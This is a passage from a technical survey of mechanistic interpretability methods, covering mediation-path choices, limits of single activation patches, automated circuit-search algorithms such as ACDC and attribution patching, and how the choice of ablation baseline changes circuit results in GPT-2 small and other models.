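Interactions also allow an effect to be divided among paths in more than one way. With one mediator, the interaction can be counted in either the direct or the indirect effect, a choice that *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* calls "somewhat arbitrary". It also counts the choices when there are two mediators and the first can affect the second.

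When the first of two mediators affects the second, four paths lead from cause to outcome: through the first mediator alone, through the second alone, through both, and through neither. The effect along each path depends on whether each of the other three carries the old value or the new one, so it has 2³ = 8 versions. Choosing one version for each path gives 8⁴ = 4,096 possible sums. Exactly 24 of them equal the total effect in general, one for each of the 4! orders in which one can switch the four paths from the old value to the new. With n mediators there are (2ⁿ)! orders, which is 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four.

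The earlier network with components f₀ and f₁ has this structure. The path through both components has an effect of 1 in the 12 of 24 orders where it is switched on before the path through f₁ alone, and an effect of 3 in the 12 where it is switched on after. The difference of 2 is the cross term from the squaring in f₁. This term requires both paths, and there is no algebraic reason to credit it to one rather than the other.

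If there are no interactions, all 24 splits agree. The paper's data come close to this, with little evidence of interaction. Among 1,275 Russian men, heavy drinking raised systolic blood pressure by an estimated 7.63 mmHg, and the part that ran through a liver enzyme alone was between 2.85 and 3.10 mmHg in every version. For the Name Mover L9H9, by comparison, the pure effect is almost nine times the total effect.

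One way to choose is by which comparison matters in practice. When the cause is a new drug, the paper suggests holding the other paths at their values under standard treatment, because patients start there. Circuit researchers seldom have such a natural starting point, since many prompt pairs work equally well with the clean and counterfactual labels swapped.

Another option is to average each path's effect over the 24 splits, which gives its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. The version with every other path old and the version with every other path new each get a weight of 1/4, and the six in between get 1/12 each. In the small network, the averages for the four paths are 2, 2, 1 and 1. The averages always sum to the total effect, but the statisticians know of no experiment that these averages describe when there are two or more mediators. They recommend also reporting how much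 the versions vary.

### What single patches leave undetermined

Circuit explanations often apply an effect measured in one setting to another. For example, a Name Mover that contributes 0.5 to the logit difference may contribute a different amount after an upstream head changes. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* works out when single patches could show whether the contribution stays the same.

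Summarise the outputs of an upstream head and a downstream head by one number each, a and b, both 0 on the clean prompt. Suppose that b simply copies a unless someone intervenes. When an experimenter patches the upstream head, b follows, so she sees only states in which b = a. When she patches the downstream head, a stays at 0. Now consider two theories of the output:

Y = a + b, and Y = a + b + 5a(b − a).

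The extra term is zero whenever a = 0 or b = a, so the two theories agree on any patch made on its own. But if she sets a to 1 while holding b at 0, the first theory predicts 1 and the second predicts −4.

The paper calls the set of all such undetectable differences the blind space of an experiment. This space depends on which theories one considers. If they are polynomials of degree three or less, a theory about two components has ten coefficients. When the connection is a straight line, single patches determine only seven combinations of these coefficients, so they miss three of the ten dimensions, or 30 percent. With five components they miss 40 of 56, or 71.4 percent. Other connections hide less. A normalisation step hides only terms of degree five or higher, and a softmax, the function that produces attention weights, hides no polynomial.

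In trained models, patching one layer at a time gave weak evidence of the hidden term rather than none. Tests covered 185 runs in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, each with a pair of attention layers, and in every run each cubic term had at least some effect under single patching. The hidden term was then estimated from the connection between the two layers, without using the model's outputs. In 171 runs, its mean square was more than ten times larger when both layers were patched at once than when they were patched one at a time. Some random terms also reach ratios near ten, but in 180 runs the predicted term had a higher ratio than 95 percent of them.

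These numbers describe how visible an interaction would be if the model had one, but they don't show that it does. The researchers also chose this analysis after inspecting the runs.

### The four-point test

The same paper proposes a direct measurement. Let Y(u, v) be the logit difference when an S-Inhibition head outputs u and a Name Mover outputs v, with 0 standing for a head's clean output. The test calculates the Name Mover's effect before and after a change in the S-Inhibition head:

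before = Y(0, v) − Y(0, 0), and after = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0).

An ordinary patch measures only the "before" effect. Let T be the "after" effect minus the "before" effect. If T is zero, the two effects are equal, so the patch also gives the "after" effect. Otherwise, the "after" effect has to be calculated from two outputs, and patching a single component doesn't generally give either one. For example, patching the S-Inhibition head alone doesn't give Y(u, 0), because the Name Mover then recomputes its output.

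The researchers paired four S-Inhibition heads with three Name Movers in GPT-2 small and tested 256 combinations of outputs for each pair and prompt. In the median run, the root-mean-square change in the Name Mover's effect across these combinations was 2.62 percent of the effect's typical size. The largest change within a run had a median of 17.4 percent. The two missing measurements were necessary in practice as well as in theory, because a cubic model fitted to the single patches predicted T with a median error of 7.45 logits, whereas guessing zero gave an error of 0.010.

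A preregistered replication used 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates. The change met both criteria for being small in all eight templates. The researchers still call the result exploratory because they designed the original analysis after seeing the data, and because their registered plan required every criterion to pass. One criterion, a comparison with heads that have no known role in the task, was inconclusive because most of those heads' interactions were too small to distinguish from numerical error.

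The small change also concerns only one way the two heads could interact. S-Inhibition heads affect the answer mainly by changing where the Name Movers attend, and so what they write. The test fixes what the Name Mover writes, so it excludes this effect and measures only whether later layers add the two heads' outputs together, which they nearly do. That result is compatible with the INT of 1.236 for the S-Inhibition head L8H6, because the Name Movers' outputs can change when INT is measured. Elsewhere in the circuit, knocking out the three Name Movers even changes the sign of the Negative Name Mover L10H7's total effect, from −1.25 to +0.27.

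## Automated circuit search

GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges between its components, so nobody can test every possible circuit. Search programs instead score each edge or component by estimating some effect it has, and keep those with the highest scores. A search can go wrong because the estimate is inaccurate or because the circuit claim is about a different effect.

### Removing edges one at a time

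Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) in their 2023 paper *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. It was an early attempt to automate the search for circuits, which researchers had been doing by hand.

1. Start with the whole graph and choose a threshold, τ.
2. Go through the nodes from the output back to the input, and take each node's incoming edges one at a time.
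3. Give the edge its value from the counterfactual prompt, leaving all earlier replacements in place. Measure how much further this moves the output from the intact model's, using the KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical.
4. If the increase is smaller than τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.

On the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, ACDC kept 68 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

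Step 3 measures an edge's noising effect with all previously removed edges set to their counterfactual values, so the score depends on the order of removal. Conmy and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer in which two active heads feed an OR gate. Removing the first head's edge changes nothing, so ACDC discards it. Removing the second head's edge then destroys the output, so ACDC keeps it. Reversing the order would reverse which head is kept. In a trained two-layer model, the researchers also got better circuits for induction when they tested each layer's heads in increasing order of index, although the indices are arbitrary.

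The threshold τ similarly affects what the search keeps. The earlier neuron has an activation of 0 with neither input, 0.95 with one and 0.99 with both. If each removal is scored by the drop in activation, a search with τ = 0.03 keeps both inputs, because removing either lowers the activation by 0.04. With τ = 0.1, it keeps only one. The threshold also limits the effect of each removal but not their combined effect, so a thousand removals that each score just below τ could together change the output by almost a thousand times τ.

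ACDC's results also changed with the output measure. Conmy and colleagues tested how well it separated the edges of the published indirect-object circuit from the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.87 with the KL divergence and 0.59 with the logit difference. Searches that used the logit difference missed the Negative Name Movers, whose removal improves that measure.

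### A linear estimate of a patch

ACDC tests each edge once, and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) are therefore wrong to state in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that its compute grows exponentially with the number of nodes. ACDC still needs tens of thousands of forward passes per prompt pair in GPT-2 small. The alternative that Syed et al. propose builds on attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all the single patches from two forward passes and one backward pass.

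Let m be a component's activation on the clean prompt and m' its activation on the counterfactual prompt. Let Y(m) be the output of the clean run as a function of that activation, with everything downstream recomputing. A Taylor expansion around the clean value gives

Y(m') = Y(m) + (m' − m)·∇Y(m) + ½(m' − m)ᵀH(m' − m) + …,

where ∇Y is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Noising measures Y(m) − Y(m'). Dropping everything after the gradient term leaves

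total indirect effect ≈ (m − m')·∇Y(m).

A single backward pass computes this gradient for every component. If the gradient comes from the counterfactual run instead, the same product estimates the pure indirect effect, so the choice of run determines which effect is estimated.

Syed and colleagues score an edge by multiplying the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input. This works because the receiver's input is a sum that includes the sender's output. They rank edges by the absolute value of their scores and keep the top k. They can't use the KL divergence because it is at its minimum when nothing has been replaced. Its gradient there is zero, so every edge would score zero.

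Edge attribution patching recovered published circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. Syed and colleagues then compared its estimates with exact patching on a task about completing Python documentation. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were typically about twice the true effects. Accurate estimates therefore don't explain the good circuit recovery. Matching a published circuit isn't a test of accuracy either, since the people who drew those circuits may have missed important edges and included unnecessary ones.

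### A saturating example

Suppose the output is Y = min(m, 1), where m is a component's activation, so Y rises with m until it levels off at 1. The activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt. In a second version, two components with activations m₁ and m₂ contribute to the output, so Y = min(m₁ + m₂, 1). Each activation is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt. The table gives the score of one component in each version.

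| Score | One component | One of two components |
|---|---|---|
| Exact noising effect | 1 | 0 |
| Estimate from the clean gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Exact denoising effect | 1 | 1 |
| Estimate from the counterfactual gradient | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient averaged while only this component moves | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient averaged while everything moves together | 1 | ½ |

With one component, the clean gradient gives an estimate of zero because the output is flat at m = 2, while the counterfactual gradient gives twice the true effect. Integrated gradients, a method from earlier work on explaining predictions, corrects both errors by averaging the gradient along the straight line from m' to m before multiplying by the change. With enough steps, this gives the exact patching effect.

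With two components, the clean gradient correctly gives 0, because removing either component alone doesn't change the output. But the two together produce the entire output, so a researcher who concludes that neither matters has accurately estimated an effect that doesn't answer her question. Integrating more precisely along one component's own line would also give 0.

Integrating separately for every component takes a lot of computation, so *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) uses a faster version, EAP-IG. It moves the whole run from one prompt's values towards the other's in a few steps and averages the edge gradients along the way. In the example, this gives each component a score of ½. The two scores add up to the joint effect of 1, so the search no longer misses the pair. But patching a single component never changes the output by ½, so EAP-IG does not estimate a noising or denoising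 effect.

The published results fit this. With one step, EAP-IG is the same as edge attribution patching. With two steps, it found unfaithful circuits for the greater-than task, but with three or more, its circuits were about equally faithful on all three tasks tested. The researchers chose five steps, whereas the usual advice for integrated gradients is 20 to 300. They also found that EAP-IG's scores approximated activation patching poorly, even though the circuits were faithful.

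### Correcting for curvature

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) try to approximate the exact noising effect more closely by adding the second-order term of the Taylor expansion. Calculating the full Hessian H would be impractical, but they need only its product with the change in the activation, which they get from a second backward pass. The remaining error shrinks with the cube of the change instead of its square. For large changes, they split the patch into K equal steps and correct each one, which reduces the bound on the error by a factor of K².

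Most of the error has been traced to how the rest of the network responds. Some earlier fixes were based on the assumption that it came from the patched component's own nonlinearity. In three models, the curvature of the whole downstream computation was between 2 and 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting with the local curvature produced errors of more than 750 percent.

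Their main experiment covers fourteen combinations of model and task, with models of 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The output is the log-probability of the correct next token. Counterfactual prompts swap the names in indirect-object sentences and insert a random token in the other tasks. They average the error over the five components with the largest true effects, then divide it by the range of the true effects. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

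| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Too expensive |
| Gemma 2 2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |

The integrated gradients here move one head at a time, so they estimate the same effect as the correction. With equal compute, the five-step correction was significantly better on two of nine tasks and tied on seven. On Llama, integration would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task, while the one-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours on the larger models.

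The last two rows are less encouraging. On Pythia-410M, a single correction overshot and doubled the error. Integration on the same model had an error of 17.3 percent with ten steps and 18.5 percent with 35, although more steps should eventually bring it to the exact effect. Either the output changes too abruptly for 35 steps to capture, or some of the error doesn't come from curvature.

Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. They suggest calculating it for every component and correcting only those with high scores. But the score uses the same second-derivative product as the correction, so computing the score already requires computing the one-step correction. The score can save work only by showing where to use more steps.

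It is also unclear what the fast version computes. Zhang and Wang attribute its speed to calculating the product for all components together and then reading off each one's share. In a single joint product, each share would include curvature between that component and the others as well as curvature along its own change, whereas patching one component involves only curvature along its own change. For their tests on whole circuits, they used separate scores for each edge.

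On the indirect-object task, the Previous Token head L4H11 has a true noising effect of 0.765, the seventh largest in GPT-2 small. Attribution patching estimates this effect at 0.174 and ranks the head 27th. The correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. However, the head's pure effect on pABC prompts is close to zero, so even an accurate estimate of that effect would leave the head out of the circuit.

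### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Brunello and colleagues used for their path search, measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes. A faithfulness of 0 means the circuit does no better than a model with everything replaced, and 1 means it does the same as the intact model. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and the circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1.

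The five-step correction beat edge attribution patching and EAP-IG on both measures in five of the six settings that Zhang and Wang report. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the CPR was 1.19 with edge attribution patching, 1.83 with EAP-IG and 2.24 with the correction. The exception was the same task in Gemma 2 2B, where the CPR was 3.29 with EAP-IG and 2.15 with the correction.

A CPR of 3.29 means that the circuits produced, on average, more than three times the intact model's effect. A search can achieve this by leaving out components that work against the right answer. This raises the CPR but worsens the CMD, because the circuit becomes a worse description of the model.

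### Sampling sets and pinning witnesses

The estimates above each target the effect of one component or edge, except those that move everything together. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) instead scores sets of components, and stops other components from compensating for the set by pinning some downstream components, called witnesses, to their values from the unpatched run. The term comes from the study of actual causation, where one can show that Suzy's throw broke the bottle by holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit it.

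For a set of components M and a set of witnesses W, their main measure is

Y(a) − Y(a, M(a'), W(a)).

This is the total indirect effect if there are no witnesses. Adding witnesses makes it a path-specific effect, because a change in M can then reach the output only along paths that avoid W.

To see how pinning works, suppose the output is Y = s + c, where s is the output of a primary component and c = 1 − s is the output of its backup. On the clean prompt, s = 1, so c = 0 and Y = 1. Setting s to 0 raises c to 1, and Y doesn't change. If c is pinned at its clean value of 0, setting s to 0 lowers Y from 1 to 0, which is the full direct effect of s.

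The same thing happens in the indirect-object circuit. Without witnesses, the Name Movers score 0.14 and their backups score 0.74. Averaging the scores over different sets of witnesses raises the Name Movers to 1.16 and lowers the backups to 0.60.

Researchers seldom know which components to pin, so the method draws both M and W at random and averages the effect. This average is called the witness-integrated set effect. Estimating it separately for every head in a large model would take too many runs, so the method uses a search called JuntaLearner, which learns which sets are worth testing.

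1. Give every head an adjustable weight, which determines how likely the head is to enter a set.
2. Draw several sets of a fixed size, with witnesses if the settings call for them, and measure each set's effect on the same prompt pairs.
3. Use gradients to raise the weights of heads that contribute to large effects.
4. Reduce the set size and continue. In GPT-2 small, the sizes are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1.
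5. Rank the heads by the gradients recorded during training, after limiting the influence of any single step.

Large sets can reveal effects that appear only when several heads change together, and smaller sets help to tell the individual heads apart. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues say that the algorithm never estimates the witness-integrated effect, and they leave open how its final ranking relates to that effect in theory.

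### Results and cost

They tested the search on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using five tasks: indirect objects, subject–verb agreement, two-digit addition, induction, and tracking which object is in which box. Besides faithfulness, they measured "kill", the share of the behaviour lost when the circuit itself is given counterfactual values, and "net", the kill score minus the average damage to the model's other tasks. They averaged each score over circuit sizes, with extra weight for small circuits and no credit for values above 1.

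| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each case | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact noising of single heads | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

Matryoshka Attribution is another method from 2026 that learns its ranking. The noising and gradient methods in the table rank heads by signed effect, which puts harmful heads last. Ranking by absolute effect instead lowers the scores for exact noising to 0.56, 0.50 and 0.40.

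With one setting per model, JuntaLearner scores almost the same as exact noising of single heads. The top row is better, but it reports the highest-scoring setting for each task and measure. The researchers tried 24 to 76 settings per case, so some of this advantage probably comes from selection.

The results also give little support for using witnesses as a search tool. The three one-per-model settings pin no witnesses. Pinning every eligible head lowered all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3, it raised the net score but lowered the other two. One likely reason is that pinning can block the mechanism along with the compensation. An S-Inhibition head affects the answer mainly through the Name Movers, so pinning them removes most of its measured effect.

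Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues regard the benefit of starting with large sets as the clearest sign that sets matter. The estimates from their statistical model of the training runs are better for shrinking sets than for single heads on every model and measure, but all nine differences are smaller than one posterior standard deviation. These results are consistent with a real benefit but are weak evidence for one.

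JuntaLearner was run once, without tuning, on all twelve model-task pairs in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which cover four models and six tasks. Matryoshka Attribution had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits outperformed the intact model. JuntaLearner did far better on circuit-model distance (CMD), with 1 − CMD summing to 9.1 over the twelve pairs, compared with 1.0 for Matryoshka Attribution. JuntaLearner also scored better on kill and net, but Matryoshka Attribution had better faithfulness when small circuits were given more weight.

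Matryoshka Attribution trains by replacing everything outside a candidate circuit, as a faithfulness test does, while JuntaLearner trains by replacing the circuit itself, as a kill test does. To some extent, each method does well on the effect it trains on.

The compute JuntaLearner needs depends on the number of training steps, sets and prompts, but not on the number of candidate heads. On Llama's 1,024 heads, training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for exact noising of every head. On the two smaller models, training was two to eight times slower than exact noising.

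### What an averaged score supports

In the example with s and c, suppose the experimenter patches s and pins the backup with probability p. The effect is 1 when she pins it and 0 when she doesn't, so the average is p. She can get any score between 0 and 1 for the same component in the same network by changing how often she pins the backup. A witness-averaged score therefore supports only a claim about how far the output falls, on average, under a stated sampling scheme, which specifies the size of the sets replaced and the share of downstream components pinned.

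The size of the sets also affects the score. The researchers score a head by comparing the average effect of sampled sets that contain it with that of equally large sets that don't. They note that a head with no causal role needn't score zero. Its score will often be negative because it takes up a place that a useful head could have filled, so a negative score isn't evidence that a head does harm.

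JuntaLearner also changes its sampling scheme during training. It samples heads that have performed well more often, so it increasingly evaluates every other head alongside them. The algorithm produces a ranking of promising candidates, but the numbers used to rank them can't be directly interpreted as effects.

Once a search has proposed a circuit, researchers can measure its kill and faithfulness scores directly, without a linear estimate or witnesses. Measuring both is useful because the scores can disagree completely. For the OR gate, ACDC returns a circuit with only one of the two heads. This circuit's faithfulness is 1 because that head is enough to produce the output, but its kill score is 0 because the other head can still produce the output when the first is removed. A circuit with both heads scores 1 on both measures.

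## The choice of baseline

Faithfulness and kill scores, like the effects of single components, depend on the values that researchers insert in place of the real ones. Changing the source of these values, called the baseline, changes what the experiment measures, unlike using more prompts, which only makes the measurement more precise.

### A change of sign

In the small model with M = A and Y = A + M + 2AM, the clean input is a = 1. With the baseline a' = 0, the pure indirect effect is 1 and the total indirect effect is 3. The table shows the results for a' = −1.

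| Quantity | a' = 0 | a' = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean output, Y(a) | 4 | 4 |
| Counterfactual output, Y(a') | 0 | 0 |
| Total effect | 4 | 4 |
| Pure indirect effect | 1 | −2 |
| Total indirect effect | 3 | 6 |
| INT | 2 | 8 |

The network and the clean input are the same in both columns, and both counterfactual inputs give an output of 0. But inserting M's clean value into the counterfactual run raises the output in one case and lowers it in the other, because each unit of M changes the output by 1 + 2A. In the counterfactual run, that change is 1 when A = 0 and −1 when A = −1. In the clean run it is 3 in both cases, but the patch lowers M by 2 instead of 1 when the counterfactual input has A = −1, so the total indirect effect doubles.

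These numbers are exact, so better measurement would not make the columns agree. Even the sign of M's effect depends on the choice of a'.

### Six sources of replacement values

Circuit researchers take replacement values from six main sources. The table gives the quantity each source defines when the experimenter patches M during a clean run. In the table, x' is a random prompt from the dataset, m̄ is M's average over the dataset, ã is the clean prompt with noise in the embeddings of its key words, and m* is a constant learned by training.

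| Baseline | Quantity | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Matched prompt | Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) | How much of the output depends on M registering this particular edit to the prompt? |
| Random prompt | Average of Y(a) − Y(a, M(x')) | How much does it matter that M's value belongs to this prompt and not to another? |
| Mean | Y(a) − Y(a, m̄) | What changes if M stays at its average? |
| Zero | Y(a) − Y(a, 0) | What does M's whole output contribute, including any part that never varies? |
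| Gaussian noise | Y(a) − Y(a, M(ã)) | How much depends on M having read the key words? |
| Learned constant | Rise in loss when M = m* | How well can the model do if M carries no information about the prompt? |

Only some of these quantities are indirect effects in the sense of mediation theory. A mean or a vector of zeros usually isn't the value of M on any prompt. As with the pABC averages, there is then no a' on which to run the rest of the network, so the pure indirect effect and INT are undefined. Finding a prompt on which M happens to equal the average wouldn't help much, because other prompts might give M the same value but produce different values everywhere else in the network.

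The remaining term, Y(a) − Y(a, m), is the effect of setting M by hand on one prompt. It can be large even if the prompt has no influence on M. In the earlier version of the small model where M is always 1, zeroing M on the clean input lowers the output from 4 to 1. Replacing M with its value from a matched prompt, its value from a random prompt or its mean would leave it at 1, so the effect would be 0. A researcher may well want to count that constant contribution of 3, since the rest of the network relies on it, but it isn't part of how the network handles the difference between two prompts. Mueller notes that researchers generally consider a zero baseline unprincipled except for units whose default value is zero, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder (a separately trained network that represents activations using a few active features).

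Using the mean as the baseline has a different weakness. Suppose M is 1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, and Y = M². The output is 1 on every prompt, and swapping M's values between prompts doesn't change it. But replacing M with its mean, 0, lowers the output to 0. This would suggest that the network uses M to tell the prompts apart, when the output depends only on M's magnitude.

Noise is a borderline case. The network can process noisy embeddings like any other input, so both indirect effects exist, but nobody could type a prompt that produces those embeddings.

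### Noise against word replacement

Zhang and Nanda compared two of these baselines in 2023. One was Gaussian noise, and the other replaced key words with similar ones, such as changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in". They always inserted clean activations into corrupted runs, so their scores are pure indirect effects.

Zhang and Nanda first tested GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts, restoring the MLP activations at the last token of the subject, five adjacent layers at a time. Earlier researchers had used noise and concluded that the model recalls facts in its early and middle MLPs. Zhang and Nanda also found a clear peak near layer 16 with noise, but it hardly stood out with word replacement. Across several window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with word replacement. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, word replacement gave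 the sharper result.

They then tried to recover the indirect-object circuit from 500 sentences, corrupting only the second mention of the repeated name. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average head's. When they scored the output by the probability of the right name, the two baselines found different heads:

| Group | Word replacement | Noise |
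|---|---|---|
| Name Mover | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| S-Inhibition | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Negative Name Mover | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Duplicate Token | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Induction | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the network in a state it never encounters in ordinary use, and they offer tentative evidence from the Name Movers. On clean prompts, these heads give the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. Word replacement keeps this pattern but swaps the two names. With noise, the heads divide their attention almost evenly between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. That alone doesn't show damage, since heads with no information about which name repeats might well do the same. Better evidence comes from restoring the S-Inhibition heads, which normally direct the Name Movers' attention. This brought back the entire logit difference after word replacement but only about half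 of it after noise, so noise must also have disturbed something else that the Name Movers use.

The choice of which word to corrupt also mattered. Corrupting the first mentions of the names, instead of the second mention of the repeated name, let almost every method find all three Name Movers. The two edits change different information, so neither is a mistake.

A baseline can also limit what a score detects. When pABC names replace the originals, the probability of the original correct answer in the corrupted run is only 0.0005. A harmful head can't push it much lower, so a score based on probability misses both Negative Name Movers, though the logit difference still detects them.

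### The same circuit with different faithfulness scores

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) shows how much these choices affect the evaluation of a whole circuit. It retested the published indirect-object circuit, which had retained 87 percent of the model's logit difference, and varied how the test removed everything else. Some versions gave scores above 100 percent and others below zero. The version closest to what the circuit's discoverers had claimed, which replaced individual edges at specific token positions, gave a median score well over 100 percent.

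Using activations from a single pABC prompt as the baseline gave lower scores than using averages over 100 such prompts, although the difference was statistically significant only when the test replaced whole nodes. When the baseline was an average, the score rose steadily with the number of prompts averaged.

These two findings probably have the same explanation. An average over a few prompts retains traces of their names, which fade as more prompts are added. A single prompt is the extreme case, because its names remain in full. The original test used about seven prompts per template, so some of the missing 13 percent may have come from leftover names rather than from heads the circuit lacked.

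The paper also examined a model compiled with Tracr, where the correct circuit should be beyond dispute. The model outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of its heads reads only token positions from the input, and these are the same for every text. Replacing the edge from the input to this head with its value from another text therefore changes nothing, while replacing it with zero destroys information the head needs. As a result, the edge belongs to the circuit only under the zero baseline.

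Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues had tested three search methods on this model. All three appeared to make mistakes because the answer key was based on a baseline of zeros, while the searches used values from other prompts. Once the answer key used the same baseline as the searches and all three methods scored edges, each recovered the circuit perfectly.

### Optimal ablation

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) propose a way to end the disagreement. They ask what the best performance the model could have achieved without a component is, where "without" means that the replacement value contains no information about the prompt. They then train a constant replacement value to keep the model's predictions as close as possible to the originals, on average over the task.

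In their account, a replacement can do harm in two ways. Deletion removes information about the prompt that later layers needed. Spoofing inserts false information, so that the model treats the prompt as a different one or receives contradictory signals. The learned constant minimises spoofing. If a replacement is drawn at random, independently of the prompt, its average loss can't be lower than that of the best constant it could draw. Therefore, if training finds the best constant, no replacement that is independent of the prompt does less damage.

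The test used the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The first column of results shows the damage from the learned constant as a share of the damage from each other baseline, for the median head or MLP. The second shows how closely each baseline's ranking of components agrees with the ranking from matched prompts with unrelated names.

| Baseline | Learned constant's damage relative to it | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
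|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11% | 0.590 |
| Random prompt | 18% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33% | 0.825 |
| Mean over the matched prompts | 32% | 0.833 |
| Matched prompt | 89% | 1 |
| Learned constant | 100% | 0.907 |

The difference was also large for circuits. With 1,000 edges, the best circuits had a loss 32 percent lower with learned constants than with matched prompts, 62 percent lower than with means and 88 percent lower than with random prompts. Li and Janson conclude that the older baselines mostly measure spoofing.

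Part of this result is true by definition, since the best constant can't do worse than the mean. The comparison with matched prompts is more informative. Circuits did better with constants than with matched prompts, even though a matched prompt shares the original's template and so contains some information about it, while a constant contains none.

Even so, spoofing isn't always an error. Suppose the output copies M, which is 0 on half the prompts and 10 on the rest, and the loss is the squared error:

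- The best constant is 5, and it gives a loss of 25.
- A random prompt has the wrong value half the time, so the average loss is 50.
- A matched prompt that always has the other value gives a loss of 100.

Li and Janson would count half of the random prompt's 50 as spoofing. But someone who wants to know whether M carries the difference between two prompts is trying to make the network treat one prompt as the other. The relevant figure for her is the 100, and the best constant only shows what happens when M gives no information favoring either prompt.

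The learned constant for a component also depends on which other components are removed, so Li and Janson have to train the constants and the circuit together. Two circuits of the same size may then have different baselines. *MIB* (2025), which introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, uses the same name, "optimal ablation", for a method that learns each component's constant separately before the search. It also trains the constants so that the ablated model predicts the correct text, whereas Li and Janson train theirs so that it reproduces the original model's predictions. For a Negative Name Mover, training on the correct text tends to undo the head's harm, while training on the model's predictions tends to preserve it.

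### Swapped names and unrelated names

Even two matched prompts can lead to different circuits. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' comparison, noising and denoising ranked GPT-2 small's heads much more similarly with swapped names (a correlation of 0.919) than with pABC names (0.509). Swapping might therefore seem safer.

The choice of baseline also changes which heads appear in the circuit. With swapped names, all four Induction heads drop out of the top 26 heads ranked by noising, including L5H5, which ranks second with pABC prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute this to INT, which largely disappears when the names are swapped.

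A simpler reason may be that the two prompts are too similar. Swapping the names turns "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" into "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The repeated name comes second in the first clause of both prompts, so a signal about where the repetition occurred is the same in both runs, and patching it has no effect. Patching between these prompts can reveal only a signal about which name was repeated. The pABC prompt contains no repetition, so it exposes both kinds of signal. Noising and denoising can therefore agree closely even when an experiment has missed part of the mechanism, because the two prompts differ too little to reveal it.

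The choice between a single matched prompt and an average of such prompts may matter less. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interactions among four early MLPs on the greater-than task with both baselines, using prompts whose starting year ends in 01. The interaction for each of the six pairs had the same sign under both baselines, and most of the values were close, such as −0.286 and −0.282 for the first two MLPs. Both baselines came from the same set of prompts, so they removed the same information.

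### States that no prompt produces

A common argument for matched prompts is that they supply activations the network really produces. Zhang and Nanda recommend word replacement for this reason. But inserting a real activation into another run can still create a combination of activations that never occurs naturally, and researchers disagree about what they can learn from such a combination.

The clearest example comes from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They studied patches that change an activation along only one direction and leave the rest of it alone. Their toy network turns a number x into three hidden values and then adds them with weights 0, 2 and 1:

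h = (x, 0, x), and y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The third value carries x to the output. The first also contains x but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, meaning it is 0 on every input.

Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and patch from x' = 5. Patching h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. If we instead patch along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, the difference of 4 in h₁ is split equally between the two values, which gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2·2 + 1 = 5. The direction appears to carry x, although neither h₁ nor h₂ contributes to the output in a normal run. The output changes because the patch transfers variation in the disconnected value, h₁, to the dormant one, h₂.

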